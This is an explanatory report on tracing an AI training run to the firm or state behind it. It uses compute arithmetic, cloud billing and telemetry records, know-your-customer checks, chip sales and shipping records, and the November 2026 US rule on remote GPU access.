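# Tracing an AI training run to a firm or state through compute, cloud and chip records

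## What it takes to link a model to whoever trained it

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It starts with more or less random weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Training a large language model usually takes weeks or months and uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The result is a file of weights. Some developers keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish it, which makes the model "open-weight". The file doesn't have to include its developer's name, and anyone who copies it can put another name on it.

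The computation is harder to hide because it takes thousands of chips, which generate electricity bills and often cloud invoices. The firms that sold, shipped, housed and rented out those chips also keep records for their own purposes. An investigator might trace such records back to the firm or state behind a model. A government could want to do this after a suspected breach of its export rules, or a court after a model has done damage. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts attribution after an incident among the main uses of the records of compute providers, the firms that rent out computing capacity. It compares these records to those that banks and telephone companies must keep for law enforcement.

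### Why a large run needs thousands of chips

Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Processors called AI accelerators do this work. The H100, the Nvidia accelerator behind most of the well-known models of the mid-2020s, has a peak speed of roughly 1e15 FLOP per second (a one followed by fifteen zeros). At the lower speeds reached in real training, one H100 would take about 900 years to complete a run of 1e25 FLOP.

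Developers therefore spread the work over many chips. At each step, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the weights should change, and the chips combine their results before the next step begins. One slow chip or cable delays the rest, so developers place the chips close together on fast links and run them day and night. Heim and colleagues describe clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, and wrote in 2024 that large runs needed chips in one physical place. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely, loosens that requirement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that using more chips also accounts for some 40 to 48 per cent of the growth in the largest runs.

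### Who makes, houses and rents the chips

Nvidia designs the H100 and its successors, and contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, make them. Nvidia often sells the chips to a server assembler, which builds them into machines and sells those on. A data-centre operator supplies the building, cooling and network connections, and a utility or an on-site plant supplies the power. The compute provider may be a "hyperscaler" (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and a few others) or a "neocloud", a smaller firm such as CoreWeave that specialises in renting out accelerators.

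Most developers of the most advanced models do not own the chips they train on, which is why Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks "ownership, not usage". According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A developer may also own a data centre jointly with outside investors, or pledge its chips as collateral for a loan.

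Renting adds further layers between the chips' owner and the laboratory using them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that a hyperscaler will often lease capacity from a neocloud for four or five years and sell it on to an AI laboratory, because lenders give the neocloud better terms when its tenant has a first-class credit rating. The neocloud's records then list the hyperscaler as the customer. SemiAnalysis, which also brokers such deals, has heard of renters who subdivide their clusters and sublet them. Rivals rent from each other too. Planet Earth and Beyond's *This Should Pop The AI Bubble*, an opinion piece and so a weak source for the figures, puts Anthropic's rental from Elon Musk's xAI at 222,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month. In November 2026, Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* carried a report that Anthropic might not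 renew a deal for H200 chips.

### The chain from model to state

To trace a published model to a responsible state, an investigator has to link eight things: the model, the training run that made it, the type of chip, the particular chips, the site, the paying customer, the firm behind that customer, and the state behind the firm. Each of the seven links depends on different records, held by different parties.

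| Join | Records that can establish it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Model to training run | Technical report, training logs, intermediate copies of the weights | The developer |
| Training run to type of chip | The developer's own account; possibly a hardware fingerprint, a pattern in the weights that betrays the kind of chip | The developer; anyone who has the weights |
| Type of chip to particular chips | Serial numbers, sales and shipping papers, logs on the chips | Chip maker, assemblers, resellers, customs |
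| Particular chips to site | Delivery and installation records, location checks, electricity use, satellite images | Shippers, site operator, utility, image companies |
| Site to paying customer | Contract, payments, chips allocated, hours used, network logs | Compute provider |
| Paying customer to firm behind it | Know-your-customer file (the provider's check on who a client is and who owns it), company registers, resale contracts | Compute provider, registries |
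| Firm to state | Headquarters of the ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership), shareholdings, state funding or orders | Registries, governments |

The difficult link is probably the one between the model and its training run. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer had and for how long. Heim and colleagues think that providers could likely tell from such data whether the customer was training a large model and roughly how much computation it used. To learn more, such as what data the model was trained on, a provider would need to see the customer's code and data. The provider's records can therefore show that a large run took place without showing which model it produced. Unless the developer's own logs turn up, the investigator has to match the model to a run by size, date and type of chip, and several runs may fit.

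Tracing a model to whoever trained it requires evidence for every link in the chain. An investigator who has complete invoices and serial numbers, but nothing that ties the model to the training run, can prove only that a certain firm trained something large at the time. If she has a hardware fingerprint but no sales records, she can identify only a type of chip that thousands of buyers own. Uncertainty also compounds. If she is 90 per cent sure of each of the seven links, and the doubts are independent, she is only 48 per cent sure of the whole chain. An admission by the developer or a leaked message can provide evidence for several links at once, and she can then use the hardware records to check it.

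When a company trains on its own chips, there are fewer links between the model and its developer, but the evidence is worse. Google DeepMind presumably uses mostly Google's hardware, so no outside provider would have a customer file on those runs. Heim and colleagues want such companies to follow the same rules as providers with outside clients, so that they can't avoid the rules by labelling the work internal.

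The last step, linking the firm to a state, differs in kind from the others. Company registers can show where a parent firm has its headquarters, which is enough for some export rules, but whether a state is responsible for what the firm did is a legal question that needs separate evidence. The China category in Epoch AI's data covers chips sold to companies based there, but the Chinese government does not necessarily own those chips, and they may be in other countries.

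### Publisher, trainer, chip owner and fine-tuner

Much confusion about who "made" a model comes from treating four questions as one: who published it, who ordered the training run, who owned the chips, and who fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller scale, that adapts a finished model for a particular purpose.

Suppose a start-up releases a chatbot under its own name. It made the chatbot by fine-tuning open weights from a laboratory in another country for a week on a few dozen rented chips. The laboratory had ordered the original run a year earlier, on chips that belonged to a cloud company. A reporter who looks only at the download page will name the start-up, and one who starts from chip sales will name the cloud company. Both will be wrong, because the trainer, as meant here, is whoever decided on the main run and directed it, which in this case was the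 laboratory.

Public databases can mislead on the same point. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the training-compute figure in its model database includes the computation that went into any earlier model used as a component, while fine-tuning has a separate column. An investigator who searched the start-up's accounts for a rental contract matching its chatbot's total would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the start-up had hidden one.

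### The arithmetic of a run of 1e25 FLOP

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how much computation it took to train a model. One is to count the operations that training required, and the other is to multiply chip time by the chips' actual speed. The first starts from the model and the second from the hardware, but both give a figure in FLOP, which an investigator needs to compare a model with a data centre's records.

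The hardware side, run backwards, gives the chip time that a run of known size needs:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Memory and network delays keep it well below 100 per cent. At 35 per cent utilisation, a chip with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second delivers 3.5e14 FLOP per second, so a run of 1e25 FLOP takes 2.86e10 chip-seconds, or about 7.9 million chip-hours. Finishing the run in 90 days (2,160 hours) requires about 3,700 chips. At 1.4 kW a chip, counting the servers and cooling, the site draws about 5 MW. At $2 a chip-hour, the computation costs about $16 million.

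The chip count depends on the schedule. The same chip-hours fit 11,000 chips for a month or 1,800 for half a year, so an investigator who looks only for clusters of about 3,700 will miss most of the possibilities. Some of the other inputs matter more than others:

| Change to the example | Chip-hours | Chips for 90 days | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 million | 3,700 | 5 MW | $16 million |
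| Utilisation 30% | 9.3 million | 4,300 | 6 MW | $19 million |
| Utilisation 50% | 5.6 million | 2,600 | 3.6 MW | $11 million |
| Price $2.74 an hour | 7.9 million | 3,700 | 5 MW | $22 million |
| Run three times smaller | 2.6 million | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | $5 million |
| Run three times larger | 23.8 million | 11,000 | 15 MW | $48 million |

The utilisation figure is fairly reliable. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large distributed runs, and varying the figure within that range changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

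The chip's peak speed is less certain. It depends on the number format, since an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI has to guess the format when a developer does not give it. The example's chip is also no longer the newest. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A chip with twice the peak, if anything an underestimate for a Blackwell B200, would cut the count to about 1,800. An investigator who does not know the type of chip therefore cannot say much about how many to look for.

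Epoch AI's estimates support the power figure. An H100 draws up to 700 W. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server, a ratio it takes from Nvidia's own eight-chip machine, and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in an efficient modern data centre, which gives 1.38 kW per chip. Its rougher rule, that a site draws about twice as much power as its chips, gives nearly the same result. Five megawatts is small by current standards. SemiAnalysis describes AI laboratories' long leases as deals for 50 MW, 100 MW or more, so the whole example would use a tenth of a 50 MW lease.

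Two dollars an hour is now too low a price for renting an H100. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's index. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run costs about $22 million at the completed-rental rate and $28 million at the advertised one.

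The price matters little in searching for the hardware, but it matters in tracing payments, where the contract terms matter more than the hourly rate. Most large neoclouds prefer to rent out capacity for at least a year. A customer who signed for 3,700 H100s for a year at $2.35 per GPU-hour would owe about $76 million, and its bank statements would show no payment close to $16 million.

### Estimating the size of a run from the model

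By far the most important input is the 1e25 itself. For a dense language model, one that uses all its weights on every token, the usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, or weight, for each token, and a token that the developer runs through the model twice counts twice. Two of the six come from making a prediction, when the chips do one multiplication and one addition per weight. The other four come from the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the prediction. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches 1e25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

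A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so Epoch AI counts only the active experts when estimating training compute. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are used for any one token, also takes about 1e25 FLOP to train on the same 17 trillion tokens. Putting the full trillion into the formula would give 1e26 FLOP and an estimate of 37,000 chips instead of 3,700.

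Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, and the published architecture gives the number of active experts. The model file does not include the number of training tokens. That figure usually comes from the developer's report, so the investigator is relying on the party she may be investigating. When the developer doesn't report it, Epoch AI estimates training computation from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models for which both are known. This method works best among models of similar efficiency, and an unknown developer's efficiency is also unknown.

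Epoch AI gives its estimates error ranges that are meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. The range is a factor of three in either direction if the developer has reported the details or only the utilisation has to be guessed. It is a factor of ten for more ambiguous cases, and a factor of 31 for estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible guesses. GPT-4 falls in the widest class because Epoch AI knows its hardware and training time only from second-hand reports. In the example, a factor of 31 means anywhere from about 120 to 114,000 chips, which is too wide a range to help identify a customer.

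### Checking a suspect and searching for an unknown

The precision an investigator needs depends on whether she already has a suspect to confirm or exclude, or has only a model and no idea who trained it.

Once there is a suspect, hardware records are most useful for ruling it out. For example, a suspect that had only 500 H100-class chips for 90 days would get about 1.4e24 FLOP from them at 35 per cent utilisation, a seventh of the 1e25 FLOP that a model was estimated to need. If that estimate is accurate to within a factor of three, the run took at least 3.3e24 FLOP and the suspect can be ruled out. If it is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the run could have taken as little as 1e24 FLOP, which the suspect could have supplied. Ruling out the suspect also depends on it having no other compute. Epoch AI's figures for Chinese owners leave out smuggled chips, and a Chinese company can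 also rent capacity abroad.

Showing that a suspect had enough chips for a training run is far weaker evidence than showing that it had too few. If the reported size of Anthropic's rental from xAI is right, it could hold sixty runs like the example at once, so spare capacity on that scale is almost no evidence about any one of them. To confirm a suspect, the investigator needs records of which chips the provider allocated to the customer and for which weeks, and must check whether the timing fits the model's release. Heim and colleagues suggest a process similar to a selective tax audit, in which regulators with credible evidence of a new model ask particular providers to check particular customers. Such a request is narrow enough for a provider to answer and for a court to approve.

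To find an unknown developer, investigators have to ask every provider which customers used about 7.9 million chip-hours in the right months. The answers will include many firms that trained other models or none. If there are 300 such customers, a test that wrongly flags one in twenty will flag about 15 innocent firms, along with the real developer if it is on the list. Epoch AI also projects that the field will grow, with the number of models above 1e26 FLOP, ten times the compute in the example, rising from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030.

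The small number of providers that can host work on this scale helps the investigator. Heim and colleagues point out that there are far fewer of them than banks, which already check their customers. But a developer that owns its chips, or rents them from a provider in a country that will not cooperate, never appears on the list, so finding no match does not rule out such a developer.

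## Cloud and data-centre customer records

A provider that cooperates can usually supply much of what an investigator needs, because it already collects that information to run its business. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. Providers gathered customer data to send bills, market services, keep machines running, catch fraud and meet legal duties.

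### What the records show about a run

| Record | What it helps to establish | How far a customer can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment: names, identity documents, tax numbers, bank or card details, IP addresses, devices | Who opened the account, who paid, and where people logged in from | Much of it |
| Contract, chips allocated and hours used | The largest run the customer could have done, and its earliest and latest dates | Hardly at all |
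| Traffic into and out of the cluster | When the training data went in, and when the weights may have left | Partly, by padding or delaying transfers |
| Hardware telemetry: power, chip and memory use, traffic between machines | Which chips worked together, and on which days | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | Which model the run produced | Providers do not normally hold it |

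Billing records are the most reliable of these. A customer can invent a company name, but the provider records how many machines the customer uses and for how long. Heim and colleagues judge those figures very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. Providers bill some machines by the second and reserve others for months at a time.

Suppose a customer reserved 4,096 H100s from 1 March to 31 August. That is 18.1 million chip-hours, or about 2.3e25 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation, which is the most the customer could plausibly have used on a single run. If telemetry shows all the chips working together at a steady rate for 80 days from 10 March, the run took only 7.9 million chip-hours, or about 1e25 FLOP. It ended in late May, so it can't have produced a model released in April.

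Network traffic can support those dates. Seventeen trillion tokens, stored as four-byte numbers, take up 68 terabytes, and a transfer of that size into the cluster in early March would be easy to spot. The finished weights are much smaller. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which could leave the cluster unnoticed among ordinary traffic. The training data may also have been in the provider's storage all along, in which case the meter at the edge of the network would not have recorded its transfer to the cluster.

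Heim and colleagues point out that the same allocation of chips could be used for one large run, several small ones or a finished model answering users' questions. Without telemetry, an investigator knows only an upper limit on the compute used.

### Telling training from other work

Providers can often tell training from other work without reading the customer's data. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside world. Inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers, tends to rise and fall with demand. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95 per cent accuracy on a public set of more than 3,000 computing jobs. They thought a 5 per cent error rate might be too high for a provider that reports its customers to a regulator.

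Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They ran 162 kinds of job, 1,404 runs in all, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second they read nine counters that the chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then labelled each run as training or something else. It identified 98.9 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty.

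The method works partly because the extra arithmetic of the backward pass uses energy, which a customer can't easily hide.

In practice, a larger share of the alarms would be false than these figures suggest, because most runs in the experiments were training runs, which is probably not true of jobs at a cloud provider. If 50 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were training runs, the classifier would catch 49 and wrongly flag about 29 others, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. A provider can avoid most of these false alarms by looking only at customers with enough chips for a large run. The experiments also used machines with at most eight chips. Training on thousands of chips is probably easier to recognise, since they all work in step, but the experiments didn't test that.

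Customers may also try to disguise a training run. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguises, such as slowing the chips down, mixing training with inference, and imitating cryptocurrency mining. The classifier still averaged 95.2 per cent accuracy on a family it had not seen before. On the hardest disguises, accuracy ranged from 43 per cent, which is worse than chance, to 87 per cent.

Numerical precision doesn't reliably distinguish training from inference. Training once needed higher precision, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have already trained large models on 8-bit numbers. According to the report, checking whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing, as they must during training, is more likely to work but could take up to three years to develop.

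These methods assume an honest provider. If the data centre's owner is the suspect, it controls the software that reads the counters and can change the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tries to avoid this weakness with a current probe that belongs to the auditor. The probe monitors the power supply of a single chip, so a large site would need many probes or a good way of sampling chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead looks for training in the power draw of a whole data centre, measured from outside the chips. Its detection rates come from simulated data and have not been tested at a real site.

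### The push for customer checks

Customer checks like those used by banks could supply the identity information that usage records lack. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for cloud computing, under which providers would check any customer that wanted enough chips to train one of the most advanced models. Microsoft supported the idea that year. Heim and colleagues later suggested that providers adopt the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's real owners. They thought the law should require providers to keep records because a developer that breaks the law may keep none of its own.

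President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 1e26 FLOP. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out, which would also have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owners. The US National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee objected that identity checks on this scale would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and making American providers less competitive. The department had not finalized the rule when the government rescinded the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the reports on training runs.

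The proposal would have helped with attribution because it covered data centres inside the United States and tied a named foreign customer to a large training run. The rule the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 covers data centres abroad and measures capacity, regardless of how the customer uses it.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, announced its interim final rule on remote access to GPUs on 15 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip exports. According to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official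 gazette. An interim final rule is binding while the agency takes comments, which in this case are due by 19 January 2027.

The central provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. The companies are those headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, and those whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of embargoed countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

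Under the ultimate-parent test, a Chinese group can't escape the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers indirect access. It applies if a customer from an unrestricted country trains, helps to train or provides a model for a restricted company. An operator that follows the rule therefore has to find out who the run is for as well as who pays for it. Investigators lack this information when a hyperscaler or a reseller appears as the customer.

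#### The threshold in chips and FLOP

An article in the National Law Review (2026) converts the threshold into numbers of chips, which BIS does not do. An H100 counts for 15,832 TPP, so it takes 758 of them to pass 12,000,000, compared with 334 of the newer B200s or 223 B300s.

At 35 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s deliver about 2.7e17 FLOP per second. Over 90 days they would perform about 2e24 FLOP, a fifth of the 1e25 FLOP run worked out earlier. The chips would draw about 1 MW and cost around $4.5 million to rent for the 90 days at $2.74 per chip-hour. At this rate, a customer would need about 14 months to reach 1e25 FLOP.

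The threshold of 758 H100s is low enough to cover a large training run on a normal schedule. Training the example model in 90 days takes about 3,700 H100s, nearly five times the threshold, and even a run a third as large would exceed it. The rule has no minimum duration, so it also covers customers who rent that many chips to serve a chatbot without training anything. A licence application shows that a restricted company had access to the chips, but the investigator still has to work out what it did with them.

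An operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips among its own sites if the sites share resources and workloads as one system. The rule counts such "linked data centres" together, even if only digital networks link them. The rule is less clear on whether an operator must add together the chips of several restricted customers in the same place. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found no definite answer, so two operators with the same clients might keep different records.

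#### The records that sellers must collect

A chip seller must now obtain enough information about a data centre's KYC checks on its customers to show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. This is wider than the headquarters test, so the records might reveal a Chinese shareholder in a company headquartered elsewhere. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the rule presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before it ships. Another National Law Review (2026) article says that BIS expects sellers to keep these records as well as obtain them.

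A seller in the United States may hold a copy of a foreign operator's customer checks, and American investigators can demand that copy without the operator's help. The copy will contain less than the operator's own files, because the seller needs to know who the customers are and how much capacity they have, but has no reason to collect hourly usage or telemetry.

The duty continues after delivery. If an operator later gives a restricted company more than the permitted capacity on chips the operator already owns, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. Operators that already provide "significant" capacity to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, if they wish to continue. Applying by then is not enough, and the rule does not define "significant". Systems that only recommend products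 or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks, are exempt, but an operator must report to BIS that it is using the exception.

The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it had not become law when the rule came out. A company that challenges the rule can ask why BIS wanted a new law for a power it now claims to have.

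According to the National Law Review's analysis of the threshold, the rule also does not cover computing power rented from a facility in the United States, because it governs exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company that rents there leaves an ordinary billing record, but section 744.24 does not require anyone to investigate its owners.

### Renting abroad, which a chip register would miss

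Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad shows why customer records matter. By the mid-2020s, US rules barred these companies from buying the most advanced chips, but they could apparently still rent time on the same chips legally in other countries. The National Law Review links this to a rise in chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, though it also raises the suspicion that some of those chips went on to China.

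If a laboratory in Shanghai leased 4,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator in 2025, a chip register would accurately show a sale to a Malaysian company, a delivery to a Malaysian address and no movement since. A location check would confirm that the chips were still there. The laboratory would appear only in the operator's customer records, or in a reseller's if it had rented through one. An investigator who went by the chips' location would attribute the Chinese laboratory's training run to Malaysia.

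Whether such a lease was lawful is now in dispute. In the new rule, BIS asserts that a restriction dating from 2023 already applied if a restricted company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's total computing power. BIS invites companies that broke this restriction to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and many operators will have relied on the agency's earlier advice. Still, every self-report would record who rented what and when, possibly from before anyone had to collect such information. The licence applications due this winter could provide the same information about current leases.

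Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (processors such as Nvidia's accelerators), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The article gives the plan only one sentence, and the details may change. Import and power figures would show how many chips a site had and roughly how hard it was running them. An investigator would still have to get the renters' identities from the operator.

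### Shell companies and resellers

Customer checks work best on developers that do not mind being identified. One that wants to hide can set up a new firm in a third country, have a local director sign the contract and pay from an account opened for the purpose. The provider will have complete and genuine records on a company that exists only to rent chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises inspectors to assume that many apparently separate cloud customers might be working for one actor.

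Technical records can sometimes show that customers under different names are working together. If two customers' machines exchange data constantly, they are probably working on the same job. Shared login addresses or a common source of payment also suggest a connection. To identify the ultimate owner, the investigator needs company registers, bank records or someone willing to talk.

Resellers cause a similar problem even without bad intent, since each firm in a chain of leases may know only the next one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to the information they are expected to have under the new rule. Until companies renegotiate those contracts, an investigator will have to follow the chain one firm at a time, with a separate legal demand for each.

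### How long the records last, and who can demand them

Providers set their own retention periods for much of this data. Heim and colleagues found that they generally keep records for as long as regulations or business needs require, and that the period varies by type of record. Invoices and contracts probably last for years because of tax and accounting rules, and US export rules require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years. Telemetry has little commercial value once the customer has left, so a provider may delete it within months. If an incident prompts an investigation a year or more after the run, the provider may still be able to name the customer but no longer have the telemetry showing that the customer was training a model.

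Storage cost is a poor reason to delete chip counter data. Reading nine counters every second on 4,096 chips for 80 days produces about 255 billion readings, or roughly one terabyte at four bytes each before compression. A law requiring providers to keep such data for large customers would cost them very little in disk space, though customers might object to providers keeping extra information about their work.

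An investigator needs a legal route to any records that exist. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act covers firms that sell storage or processing to the public, which would probably include most cloud providers. Under the Act, the authorities can subpoena a customer's name, address, payment details, login times and length of service. More detailed usage records generally require a court order, and the customer's stored files require a warrant. The authorities can also tell a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and extend that once, while they apply for the order. The preservation request is often the most urgent step because it stops the routine deletion of logs.

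The CLOUD Act of 2018 extends these powers to data held abroad by companies subject to US jurisdiction. An American hyperscaler must therefore produce records from its data centre in Johor as it would from one in Ohio. The Act does not cover an independent Malaysian operator with no American business, so the US authorities would have to ask Malaysia for mutual legal assistance, in which one government gathers evidence for another's criminal case. Such requests often take months, and the other government can refuse. They are also of little use to a private party suing over damage caused by a model.

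Records held in China are the hardest to get. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations there from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, and the government has little reason to approve a request meant to show that a Chinese company broke US export rules.

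## Chip sales, shipment and ownership records

An investigator who cannot get a provider's customer files can start instead with the companies that made and sold the chips. Many of these companies are in the United States or Taiwan, and they keep records whether or not the eventual user cooperates.

### One chip on paper

For an H100 that ends up in a rented cluster, the records start at TSMC, which makes the chip in Taiwan and logs which silicon wafer it came from and its test results. Nvidia gives the finished module a serial number, which software can also read from the hardware, and invoices the company that buys it.

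That company is usually a server maker such as Dell, Supermicro or Foxconn, which typically builds eight H100s into one server. Its production records link the eight chips' serial numbers to the server's own, and its sales records link the server to a buyer. These are probably the most useful records in the chip trade, because later records tend to identify the server and not the chips inside it.

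When a server crosses a border, the shipper files a customs entry that gives the value, weight and type of goods, the sender and the recipient. The entry may count the server as one computer, and it doesn't normally list serial numbers. Customs officials can therefore see how many machines went to Malaysia in a given month, but not which ones. The freight company's packing list may have the server's serial number, if the company still has the list.

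A distributor may buy the server next. The distributor keeps an invoice, a delivery address and, for export-controlled chips, the buyer's statement of who will use them and for what. The data-centre operator then records the delivery and the rack that holds the machine. If the operator borrowed against its chips, the lender also has a list of them and a reason to check it.

Once a chip is in a data centre, it may leave no new record outside until it breaks. A warranty claim gives the server maker or Nvidia the serial number, the fault and the current holder's address, sometimes years after the sale. A holder who should not have the chip can avoid creating this record by paying for a private repair.

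H100s still rent for more than $2 an hour, so an operator that replaces them will normally sell them and keep an invoice for its accounts. If the buyer is a broker who splits the lot among a dozen customers, Nvidia may never learn of these sales, and its records will still list the first owner.

### Why chips are easier to follow than data or algorithms

Training also takes data and algorithms, but these are much harder to trace because they are easy to copy. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and many important algorithms are in published papers. An accelerator, by contrast, costs $30,000 or more, can only be in one place at a time, and comes from one of very few factories.

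Almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, the step that joins the processor to its memory. In October 2026 Epoch AI used this bottleneck and customs records to estimate where the world's AI computing power had gone since 2022. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States received 72 per cent of it, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received about 18 per cent of the chips but around 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. The user of a chip may be outside the country that received it, like the Shanghai laboratory in the earlier example.

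Chips become harder to trace once they are sold to server makers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, presumably with a large part from Foxconn. Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from these customers was for end users based in the United States and Europe. It estimates its figures for indirect customers from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data, so even in the legal trade it is partly guessing who has its chips.

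### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Epoch AI doesn't have these invoices, so it estimates total chip sales, mainly from chip companies' revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. For Nvidia, it starts from the company's statements to investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and splits that half using analysts' figures. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centres accounted for about 88 per cent of the total, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was a little over 21 per cent.

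Epoch AI credits hyperscalers with 3 to 6 per cent more chips than their spending suggests, because they pay 5 to 10 per cent less per server than smaller buyers. It also compares each buyer's share with that buyer's capital spending. It raised Meta's share from 11 to about 13 per cent because, at 11 per cent, the fraction of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, when the company was spending heavily on AI.

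CoreWeave publishes enough data to estimate its GPU count more directly. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW of capacity, or 1,472 W per GPU. Epoch AI applied that figure, and higher ones for newer chips, to CoreWeave's 2025 power capacity, then added chips awaiting installation to reach an estimate of about 520,000 GPUs. The estimated fleet should have earned $4.93 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

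Epoch AI measures chip totals in "H100-equivalents", based on each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at that date, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 25 per cent and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. CoreWeave had about 4 per cent and xAI about 3 per cent.

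Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's share of this computing power belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't list individually. They include dozens of neoclouds, government-backed companies and national laboratories.

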